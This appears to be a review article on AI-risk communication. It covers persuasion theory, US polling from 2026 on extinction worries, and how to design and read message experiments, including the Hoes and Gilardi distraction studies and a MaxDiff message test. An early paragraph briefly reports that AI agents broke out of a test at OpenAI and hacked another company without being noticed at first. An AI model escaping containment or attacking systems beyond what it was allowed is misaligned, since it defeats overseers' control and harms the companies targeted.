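# How audiences respond to messages about advanced AI risk: framing, wording, order and reframing

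## What a message has to do, and what audiences already believe

Research on AI-risk communication examines how people respond to messages about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. These dangers range from present-day harms, such as job loss, bias and misinformation, to existential risk, which means human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Researchers, company heads, campaigners, journalists and politicians all send such messages, and each must decide which danger to name, which words to use, what to put first and how to address people who doubt the whole subject. The field is small. Most of its experiments date from 2023 to 2026, and nearly all of its theory comes from older work on health, climate and political persuasion.

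Consider the claim that companies are building AI systems they cannot reliably control. A writer could put it to a reader in four ways:

- AI systems more capable than humans could slip out of our control and kill everyone.
- AI systems more capable than humans could take most people's jobs, and nobody has a plan for what comes after.
- This summer a group of AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked another company, and neither company noticed at first.
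- No company should release a powerful new AI system until independent experts have tested it.

The third version describes a real event, the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. A reader might stop scrolling for the first version but not the fourth, yet find the fourth much easier to agree with. The job-loss version is about the reader's own income but leaves out control. That incident gives the reader something to check, but one break-in is a long way from extinction, and a reader could believe the whole account without drawing any wider conclusion. Which version works best therefore depends on the response the writer wants.

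### From exposure to action

Persuasion researchers have long divided a person's response to a message into steps, an approach that owes most to the psychologist William McGuire. In a rough version for AI risk, a message has to reach a person (exposure), hold their attention long enough for them to absorb it (attention) and make sense to them (comprehension). The person then has to believe it (acceptance), care about it (concern), support some measure in response (policy support) and act, for example by voting on the issue or writing to a legislator (action).

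If each step depends on the one before, the share of people who reach the end is a product:

P(action) = P(exposure) × P(attention | exposure) × … × P(action | policy support)

If, for illustration, 70% of people get through each of the seven steps, about 8% (0.7 to the seventh power) end up acting. A gain at one step can also lead to an overall loss. If a headline about extinction raises attention from 70% to 90% but cuts acceptance from 70% to 50%, the share of people who get through both steps falls from 49% to 45%. Some people skip steps, such as those who back a policy because their party does, without ever having felt concern, but the chain is still a useful check on any claim that a message "worked".

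Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not rank it among their top issues, according to a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that highly. Most of the 6% who ranked AI highly therefore did not think extinction likely. "Don't care" is a bit strong, since a top-two question forces AI to compete with prices, health care and everything else, and the poll came before the events of that summer. Still, a message that only persuaded more people that extinction is likely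 would add to a group that mostly ranks other issues higher.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development and banning some advanced systems. People who trusted the government favoured regulation more, while people who trusted AI companies or the technology itself favoured it less. These are correlations within one survey, so they cannot show that raising someone's concern would raise their support. They do suggest that someone who is frightened of AI but distrusts the government may still not want a law.

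Action is even harder to interpret. In a UK poll by Opinium, almost one in four people said they had stopped using AI or cut down because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. People's accounts of why their own habits changed are not very reliable, and using a chatbot less does little to bring about the extra regulation that 69% of the UK adults in the poll wanted.

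### Two kinds of frame

A frame is a choice about what a message stresses or how it words the same facts. These are quite different choices, but either can change how an audience judges the facts.

An equivalence frame changes only the wording. The Straits Times reported in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. A writer could also say there is a less than 90% chance that it won't. The two statements are logically identical, so any difference in how readers respond is due to the wording. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this kind of test famous in 1981 with a choice between two programmes against a disease. Most people chose the safe option when the researchers described the outcomes as lives saved, but most chose the gamble when they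 described the same outcomes as lives lost.

An emphasis frame changes which topic a message focuses on. The four versions above differ in emphasis, and most studies of AI-risk messages test differences of this kind. Their results are useful in practice because writers mostly choose between topics and seldom between two phrasings of one probability. The results are harder to interpret, though, because the version about the hacking incident contains facts that the version about jobs does not. If it moves readers further, they may have given more weight to a danger they already knew about, or they may have learned something new. The effect of an emphasis also varies by audience. Bullock and colleagues cite Heinrich and Witko (2024), who found that a focus on job replacement increased support for AI regulation among people who knew more about technology.

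### Careful reading, quick reading and resistance

According to the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed around 1980, people can respond differently to the same article because they put different amounts of effort into thinking about it. A reader with both the motivation and the ability to think about a message weighs its arguments against what they already know, while a reader who lacks either one relies on cues that take little thought, such as whether the speaker looks like an expert or whether other people seem to agree. Petty and Cacioppo called these the central and peripheral routes, though most reading falls somewhere in between.

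They tested the idea with Rachel Goldman in a 1981 experiment. University students heard a case for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. The researchers told some of them that the exam might begin the following year, and others that it might begin in ten years, after they had left. They also varied whether the arguments were strong or weak and whether they supposedly came from an expert commission or a high-school class. The quality of the arguments had more influence than the source on students who might have to sit the exam, while the source had more influence on the others.

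AI is only a parallel case, but a close one. A reader who thinks dangerous AI is decades away has little reason to work through an argument about it and may judge the argument by who is making it.

Views that people reach by careful thought tend to last longer and hold up better against counter-arguments. This is why continued processing matters, which means continuing to read and think about a message instead of quitting, skimming or dismissing it. It does not guarantee agreement, because a careful reader finds the flaws in a weak argument and may end up further from the writer's view than someone who saw only the headline. The model is also hard to prove wrong, because one feature of a message can play several roles in it. For example, a famous scientist's name may be a shortcut for a hurried reader and evidence for a careful one.

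Some readers resist a message for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its argument. Reactance, a term from the psychologist Jack Brehm, is the resistance people put up when a message seems to pressure them or threaten their freedom to decide. For example, a programmer who uses an AI assistant all day might read, "You must stop using these tools before they kill us all." She may well agree that the technology is risky and still come up with reasons to keep her assistant. A message that offers the same evidence but leaves the decision to her gives her less reason to resist.

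In motivated reasoning, people start from the conclusion they want. They examine evidence against it more critically, and accept evidence more easily when it suits their interests, their party or their self-image. Suppose the head of an AI company warns that AI could kill everyone. Someone who has invested in the industry and wants it left alone may dismiss the warning as marketing for a powerful product, while someone who already dislikes the industry may take it as an admission that the product is dangerous. Both readings are common. In a September 2026 poll for Politico, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

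That split may reflect ordinary caution rather than motivated reasoning. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and it is reasonable to discount claims from a speaker you distrust. Bias and caution are difficult to tell apart even in an experiment. A gentler tone can ease reactance, but it does not help much with motivated reasoning, when readers resist a message because of what they would have to give up by agreeing.

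### US opinion in autumn 2026

Americans had heard a lot about AI risk by then. In the first half of September, a researcher quit Anthropic and accused it of gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). A Reuters/Ipsos poll that month found that 69% of Americans had followed the news about AI companies asking to slow down.

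Pollsters then asked about extinction in several ways. Public First, which ran the Politico poll, asked how large the risk was. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were, and 최's Korean report on that poll, *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, gives the dates and sample. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll asked people to rate a list of risks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports the results. The comparison also includes an earlier poll by The Argument.

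| Pollster | Dates (2026) | Sample | Question, in substance | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 Sept | 2,064 adults, ±2.2 points | How great is the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity? | 63% at least moderate | The Express Tribune |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 Sept | 1,202 adults, ±3.5 points | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% very or somewhat | Quinnipiac University |
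| Ipsos for ABC News and The Washington Post | 9–13 Oct | 2,545 adults, ±2 points | How high is the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | 33% high | The Pulse of NH |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity goes extinct because of AI? | 27% likely | Jain |

The figures in this table range from 27% to 73%. Much of the spread probably comes from how great a risk respondents had to report to be counted. The Politico figure of 63% consists of 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% who called the risk significant and 26% who called it moderate. Without the moderate group, the figure is 37%, close to the 33% who told ABC's pollsters that the risk was high. The polls also differ in date and in how they recruited people, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

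Questions about slowing AI development vary just as much. Public First offered two positions, each with a reason: AI is good enough and development should pause to reduce the risks, or development should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. Pausing drew 48% and continuing drew 31%, while 22% did not know, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, conducted online over four days to 20 September (±3 points), asked whether slowing AI development would be a good or a bad thing. The Straits Times reports that 55% said good and 13% said bad, which leaves about a third with no view either way.

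CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published in September, found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's results were similar. Given four options, 47% of respondents chose to slow down, and 30% chose to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Some people who picked a pause in the Politico poll would likely have picked a milder option if Public First had offered one. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

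Audiences therefore start out with quite different levels of agreement with the four versions of the opening claim. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, about twice the share for extinction. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. A message cannot win over people who already agree with it, so a call for independent testing might be very popular and still barely change survey responses.

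### Why the date of an experiment matters

Concern about AI was widespread well before 2026. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilization, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* describes a poll from that August, conducted for the think tank AI Policy Institute, in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The questions and populations differ too much to compare that 72% with the 55% of September 2026, so the two figures don't show that support for a slowdown had fallen.

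YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is a better guide because it compares the two periods by political group. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried that AI might end humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%. Party cues may be part of the reason, given that President Trump has called the warnings a hoax, but the trend alone is not enough to establish this.

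Most experiments on AI-risk messages took place between 2023 and 2025, when participants had heard much less about the subject than people have now. For some, a paragraph on extinction may have been their first real encounter with the idea. A participant in late 2026 has probably already met it in the news, along with the reply that it is hype. Political scientists call this earlier exposure pretreatment. It could shrink the effect of a new message, because people have less left to learn and their opinions have begun to follow party lines. It could also enlarge the effect, because an actual break-in now supports a warning that once sounded like science fiction. It is not yet known which effect is stronger, and the answer may differ between liberals and conservatives.

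## How message effects are tested

The simplest way to find out whether a message works is to ask people who have just read it. Noah Wilson did this in *Effective AI Outreach*, a pilot study of 100 people in the United States. He recruited 80 through the paid research site Prolific, and the other 20 were friends and family. Each person read one of four texts about catastrophic risk. One summarised expert opinion, one explained how AI systems can take their goals too literally, one compared humanity to an eight-year-old who has to hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. When asked how the reading had affected them, 79% said they were more concerned, and 81% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. The whole survey, including the questions and payment details, took about three minutes on average.

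Wilson concluded that a short text can definitely change how people feel about AI risk. The 79% figure from his pilot can't support that, because he had no control group reading an unrelated text and didn't measure participants' concern beforehand. He instead asked them to judge how much their own concern had changed. The answer options were also skewed towards greater concern, with three grades of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned".

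### Self-reported change

Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, tested questions like Wilson's on political topics. In one test, people read about a Republican state legislator who denied a colleague's accusation of sexual harassment. Asked whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support him, 87% of Democrats said less likely, while most Republicans said it made no difference. Other participants read the description either with or without the accusation, then rated how likely they were to support him on a seven-point scale. The accusation lowered Republicans' ratings by about two points but changed Democrats' ratings by only 0.02 points, because most Democrats would not have supported him anyway.

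Graham and Coppock call it response substitution when people use a question about change to state their opinion. Across ten pieces of information and two parties, self-reported change went in the opposite direction from the experimental result in 12 of 20 comparisons. Letting people state their opinion first cut the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points. In Wilson's pilot, someone who had worried about AI for years could have ticked "much more concerned" just to make that known.

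Graham and Coppock suggest asking people for their current opinion, then asking what it would have been if they had not known a given piece of information. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* compares this format with the usual one, which asks people directly whether their opinion has changed. After a new COVID variant appeared, 39% were more concerned about COVID according to the usual format, and 17% according to the new one. The new format is an improvement, but it can't replace an experiment because people still guess wrongly about what they would otherwise have thought.

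A before-and-after survey asks the same people how concerned they are, once before they read a message and once after. Without a control group, researchers can't tell how much of any change the message caused. If the second survey comes a week later, news of another AI break-in may have affected the answers. If it comes five minutes later, people have still seen the question twice and may suspect that the researcher wants a different answer. Suppose average concern rises from 4.0 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale among people who read the message, and from 4.0 to 4.3 among a control group who read about gardening. The message then accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.5-point rise.

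### The randomised survey experiment

In a randomised survey experiment, researchers use chance to decide who reads the message. One group gets it, a control group gets an unrelated text or nothing, and everyone answers the same questions. The groups are then alike on average in age, politics and what they had already heard about AI. The treatment effect is the difference between their average answers:

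Effect = (mean of message group) − (mean of control group)

The estimate would come out slightly differently with another draw of people, and the standard error (SE) describes how much it would typically vary:

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations (SDs), or usual spread, of the answers in the message and control groups, and n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. Suppose 300 people who read a message average 4.9 on a seven-point concern scale, 300 controls average 4.6, and the SD is 1.5 in both groups. The effect is 0.3 points with an SE of 0.12, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.54. The message probably had an effect, but its size could be anywhere from trivial to fairly large. Dividing 0.3 by the SD of 1.5 gives an effect of 0.2 SD, which can be compared with results from studies that used other scales.

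Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, ran a large experiment of this type on immigration. They randomly assigned 5,198 people to watch an unrelated video, watch a teacher explain why he wanted undocumented students to get cheaper in-state college tuition, or discuss the issue with a chatbot. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support by 0.363 points (SE 0.027) compared with the unrelated video. Five weeks later the effect was 0.206 points (SE 0.032), a little more than half its original size. Many experiments stop on the first day and would miss a decline like this.

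In survey experiments, Coppock and Green (2022), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, found that changing one attitude need not change related ones, even among people whose opinions usually go together. Researchers who find that a message raises concern about extinction therefore have to ask separately about regulation. According to *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which draws on 317 studies, the relative effectiveness of different kinds of message is very similar whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Measuring attitudes or intentions can therefore help someone choose between two messages, but it does not show how many people will act on either.

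The average can also hide opposite reactions. If a message makes half its readers more concerned and the other half less concerned by the same amount, the average treatment effect is zero.

### How many people a study needs

A study with too few people can easily miss a real effect. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size. They usually test at the 5% level, which means that if a message does nothing, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm. To meet both standards, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, made up of 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% power. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error in SD units is √(2/n). The smallest effect that the study can reliably find is therefore:

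Smallest effect = 2.8 × √(2/n)

With 300 people per group, the smallest effect a study can reliably detect is 2.8 × √(2/300), or about 0.23 SD. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes 2 × (2.8/0.1)², or about 1,570 people per group.

Researchers should expect small effects. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in writing persuasive messages, such as whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses, and found that the average differences were small. If the true effect of a message is 0.1 SD, a study with 300 people per group will detect it less than a quarter of the time. When the study does detect the effect, it will exaggerate it, because with groups of that size only an estimate above about 0.16 SD counts as significant.

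Showing that one message works better than another takes even more people. If a message about extinction moves readers by 0.15 SD and one about jobs moves them by 0.10 SD, detecting the 0.05 SD difference takes about 6,300 people per group.

Wilson had 25 people per text, which is enough to detect a difference of about 0.8 SD. The loss-of-control story scored highest and the text on literal goals lowest, but the gap between them was only about 0.6 SD. The differences among the four texts were not significant (p = .179), though with groups this small, Wilson could easily have missed a real difference. He also reported an effect size (Cohen's f) of 0.228 and interpreted it as a moderate effect of the texts on concern. But Cohen's f measures how far apart the four texts' average scores were, so it would be zero if all four had frightened people equally.

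Researchers need fewer participants if they ask for people's opinions both before and after the message and adjust for the first answer. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, the number of people needed per group falls by about half (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), from 1,570 to 800. But asking about AI before the message reveals to participants what the study is about.

Testing many things at once makes false positives more likely. A study that compares four messages with a control group on five outcomes runs 20 tests. If none of the messages had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so here only results with a p-value below 0.25% would count as significant. This strict threshold also makes real effects harder to detect.

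Researchers who preregister a study publish their hypotheses, outcome measures and planned analysis before they collect the data, so readers can tell a planned test from a pattern noticed afterwards. Chen and colleagues preregistered both of their survey experiments. A preregistered study can still have badly worded questions or be far too small.

### MaxDiff and dial tests

Testing 18 messages against a control group, with 1,570 people in each group, would take almost 30,000 people. MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, needs far fewer. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) used it in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to compare 18 messages about AI risk with 1,063 people in the United States. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total.

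A simple way to score a message is:

Score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

If people saw a message 3,500 times and chose it as best 1,200 times and worst 500 times, its score is (1,200 − 500)/3,500, or 0.2. Scores can range from −1 to 1.

Every question produces one "best" and one "worst", so if all the messages appear equally often, their scores add up to zero, and some will be negative unless they all tie. The scores therefore rank the 18 messages against each other but don't show whether any of them raises or lowers support for regulation. Existential risk came last of six themes in this test, which means people found the other themes more compelling. A message about it might still persuade someone who would otherwise have read nothing on the subject.

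People's sense of what is compelling is also an unreliable guide to what changes minds. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, reports a correlation of .41 between how effective people think a message is and the attitude they hold afterwards. This correlation is across people, so it could arise simply because those who already agree with a message rate it highly. Someone choosing between two messages needs to know whether the higher-rated one also persuades more. In 2018, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe checked this in 151 pairs of messages and found that the higher-rated message was more persuasive in 58% of them, which is not reliably better than chance.

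A dial test is more detailed but has a similar weakness. People watch a speech or listen to a script, and turn a dial up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. This produces a graph of the group's average reaction second by second. Dial tests are good at finding the exact sentence that puts an audience off, which a question at the end of a survey cannot do. The research firm Engagious has used them on AI messages.

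A dial test measures approval, and people may dislike hearing something that still persuades them. A group might turn the dial down when a speaker says AI could take their jobs, yet leave more worried about AI. Each reaction also depends on what came before it. If approval falls during the second sentence, people may still be reacting to the first. To find out, researchers have to play the sentences in a different order to another group. Dial tests often use small groups and usually have no control group, so they are better for improving a draft than for estimating its effect.

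### From one text to a whole frame

A randomised experiment that tests only one article per topic can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the article, however many people take part. If an article about extinction persuades fewer people than an article about job loss, the topic may be the reason, but the extinction article may also have a dull opening or an example that nobody believes. Researchers need to test several articles on each topic to learn whether the topic itself makes a difference.

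Adding participants does not reduce the error that comes from testing only a few texts per frame. If the effects of different texts with the same frame have an SD of t, and a study uses k texts for each frame, this adds an error of about t × √(2/k) to the comparison between two frames. When t is 0.1 SD, using one text per frame leaves an error of 0.14 SD, which is larger than many of the effects researchers are looking for. Using ten texts per frame reduces it to about 0.045 SD.

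Trippenbach and colleagues used three messages for each theme, which is still few. One mental health message, in which a person says that an AI therapist made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole theme, which would otherwise have been about zero. Wilson used one text per argument and suggested that future studies use several.

Researchers often include a manipulation check, a question that tests whether a message came across as they intended. For example, they might ask readers of a frightening version how frightened they felt. O'Keefe recommends defining messages by their content, such as whether they describe people dying, rather than by readers' reactions. If a "fear appeal" is any message that scares people, then one that scares nobody is not a fear appeal, and no result can count against the theory. Answers to the fear question can still help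 to explain why a message worked. Researchers should also keep people who fail the check in the analysis, because the kinds of people who pass may differ between groups.

Participants may also guess what the study is for and give the answer they think the researcher wants. Wilson's participants read a warning about AI and were then asked whether it had made them more concerned, so the purpose was easy to guess. It is harder to guess when each person sees only one version and the control group reads something of similar length. This may be a smaller problem than it seems, because when the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson told some participants in several survey experiments what the researchers expected to find, the results changed little.

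### Measuring whether people keep reading

Most experiments measure opinions after every participant has had the chance to read the whole message. To learn whether people keep processing a message, researchers have to measure what participants do while reading or soon afterwards.

Time on the page is easy to record but hard to interpret. Wilson's participants spent 1 minute 37 seconds on the survey with the expert summary and 4 minutes 11 seconds on the one with the loss-of-control story, but the story was much longer. Adjusting for length helps, though a slow reader may be interested, confused or distracted. Quitting is a clearer sign that a message has failed to hold someone's attention, but people in paid surveys must finish to be paid, so they quit less than they would if they were reading on their own.

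Recall questions test whether people took in what they read, but a reader can remember every point in an article and still think it is nonsense. Thought listing gets closer to how people reacted while reading. Participants write down whatever went through their minds, and coders who don't know which message each participant saw sort the thoughts into favourable, unfavourable and neutral. In response to a call for independent testing, one reader might write "who would pay for the tests?" and another "they've been watching too many films". Both thoughts are unfavourable, but only the first is about the proposal. The number of relevant thoughts is a rough measure of how hard people thought about the message, although being asked to list thoughts may itself make them think harder.

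Researchers can also let people choose, after the opening paragraph, between the rest of the article and something unrelated, and record how many in each group read on. They can also vary the quality of the arguments, as Petty and Cacioppo did with the final-year exam. If strong and weak arguments persuade equally well, readers probably aren't examining them closely.

Quitting can also distort the measured treatment effect. Suppose a message changes no one's opinion. Each group has 1,000 people, half of them sceptics who rate their concern at 2 and half worried people who rate it at 6, so both groups average 4. If half the sceptics in the message group get annoyed and quit, 250 sceptics and 500 worried people remain, and their average is 4.67. The message appears to have raised concern by two-thirds of a point, but the increase comes entirely from sceptics quitting.

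Even when drop-out rates are equal, the remaining groups may differ, since sceptics may drop out after one message and people who are already anxious after the other. Asking for opinions at the start at least shows what views the people who left held. Chen and colleagues tested for unequal drop-out, which mattered because only 3,412 of their 5,198 participants, about two-thirds, answered the survey five weeks later.

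### Forced exposure and real choices

People in survey experiments are paid to read a message that most of them would otherwise scroll past, so the results are little help in predicting how many people it will reach. Participants also read more carefully than usual, which can inflate the effect on those it does reach. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how well the study's results would carry over to unskippable YouTube adverts. The median estimate was that the real effect would be about 14% of the survey effect, which would reduce an effect of 13 percentage points to less than 2. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, so the median is a rough guess.

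Barabas and Jerit (2010) directly compared survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real government announcements on the same subjects. The facts presented in the surveys changed attitudes. The announcements had no clear effect on the public as a whole, and their effects on people who had seen news coverage of them were generally smaller than the effects in the surveys.

Forced exposure also mixes people who would have chosen to read a message with people who would have avoided it. Leeper's *How Does Treatment Self-Selection Affect Inferences About Political Communication?* found that the overall average can hide differences between these two groups. One solution is to let some participants choose a message and assign the rest one at random. *Persuading the Enemy* used this design to study partisan news and found that such news was most persuasive for people who would rather have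 watched entertainment. If AI-risk messages work the same way, they may be most persuasive to people who would not choose to read them.

A field test measures what people do when nobody has recruited them for a survey. Researchers might send two versions of an email to random halves of a mailing list, then count how many people open it, sign a petition or donate. To test reach, Chen and colleagues ran an advert through Meta, Facebook's parent company, that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. The advert reached 8,253 people, of whom 73 (0.9%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. Even if those conversations had the same 13-point effect as the ones in the survey, the average effect across everyone the advert reached would be about 0.1 points.

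A click doesn't show whether the reader believed the message, and a headline about extinction may attract people who want to laugh at it. Advertising platforms also tend to show each version to the people most likely to respond to it, so two adverts may reach different audiences even when the campaigner pays for a fair comparison. Donations are better evidence of commitment because they cost money, but many donors will have agreed with the message before they saw it.

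Testing messages by their effect on rare actions also requires very large samples. If 1% of people click on one version and 1.2% on another, the second version's click rate is a fifth higher, but a test needs about 43,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Donations are usually rarer than clicks, so a small campaign may never have a mailing list long enough to compare two appeals for money.

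## Extinction or present-day harms: which theme moves people

Critics complain that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, and that they leave most people unmoved. These complaints partly conflict, since a warning that nobody cares about is unlikely to distract anyone. Researchers have tested them separately and with different methods. Hardly anyone has measured what people do after reading, which is the outcome that matters most to campaigners.

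### The distraction claim

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A month later, the journal Nature ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". That year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that talk about the end of humanity diverts attention from the harm AI is already doing, and that this suits technology companies. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo had raised a similar worry in 2016, warning that misplaced fears about AI could send effort in the wrong direction.

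Messages about extinction could distract from present-day harms in several ways. A reader might worry less about biased hiring software after an article on extinction. A newspaper might drop a story on deepfakes to make room for that article, or a legislature might hold hearings on superintelligence and none on chatbots that harm children. A survey experiment can measure only the first of these, the effect on readers.

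Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential threats, another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not tone.

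Using five items per theme was better than using one, but the control group is a weaker part of the design. Unlike the control group, people who read about extinction spent a minute thinking about AI, and that alone might change their answers.

Participants then rated existential and present-day harms. The "capability" question asked how likely it was that AI would cause a harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised after the first study that this question mixes up a harm's probability with its severity, so they added separate questions about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it occurred. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings compared with the control group. The adjusted P-values allow for the number of tests.

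| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential harm, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| Existential harm, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential harm, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Present-day harm, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Present-day harm, capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
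| Present-day harm, capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present-day harm, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Present-day harm, likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present-day harm, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Present-day harm, impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause an existential disaster. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. Most ratings of present-day harms also rose slightly, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. In the first study, the rise for present-day harms was almost two-thirds as large as the rise for existential ones. Perhaps reading about one danger of AI makes the others seem more plausible.

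The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought present-day harms would matter less if they happened. This is roughly what Hanna and Bender would predict, though the adjusted P-value of 0.051 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. Chance alone would make three or four of 69 tests significant, so some correction is necessary. But correction also makes distraction harder to detect. The fall of 0.42 had an uncorrected P-value below 0.005, so an adjusted value of 0.051, just above the threshold, is a poor reason to dismiss it. A better reason is that the third study, which was larger, found a small rise on the same scale.

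Even the third study does not rule out a slight distraction effect. Its P-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, which excludes only larger falls, such as 0.42. The estimates from the second and third studies also differ by more than chance would usually produce. This could be because half of the second study's participants were British, or because each of them rated only one statement about present-day harms, whereas participants in the third study rated all of them.

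There is good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual readers in the minutes after reading, but the effect could be different over months of news coverage. Distraction is also about priorities, and separate ratings let people score every danger highly. Someone could still rate job loss at 8 out of 10 but write to their representative about extinction instead. The first two studies also had participants rank harms and offered them a petition, but Hoes and Gilardi base their verdict on the ratings. Their results don't show whether editors, legislators and research funders become distracted, which was a large part of the original complaint.

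Whatever they had read, participants in the third study thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than present-day harm, and less likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, probably because the scale stopped at 10 and left no room to show how much worse human extinction would be than misinformation or job loss.

### The Seismic message test

The complaint that extinction warnings fail to move people rests heavily on Trippenbach and colleagues' MaxDiff test of 18 messages. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Participants answered online on 20 and 21 October 2025, and the researchers weighted the results by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

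Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children came next and were the most consistent, with all three doing about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Participants were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's summary therefore overstates the result when it describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Messages about inequality did best among people aged 25 to 34, and those about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. People aged 65 and over responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children.

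Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers. They come from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, and they want to mobilise the public so that politicians feel pressure to regulate AI. They take extinction seriously, so they have no obvious motive to make it look unpersuasive. But they had already argued on psychological grounds that extinction messages would fail, and they present the test as validating that argument. A team that expects a theme to do badly may choose weaker messages for it without meaning to. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length, which helps, but three messages per theme are too few to rule this out.

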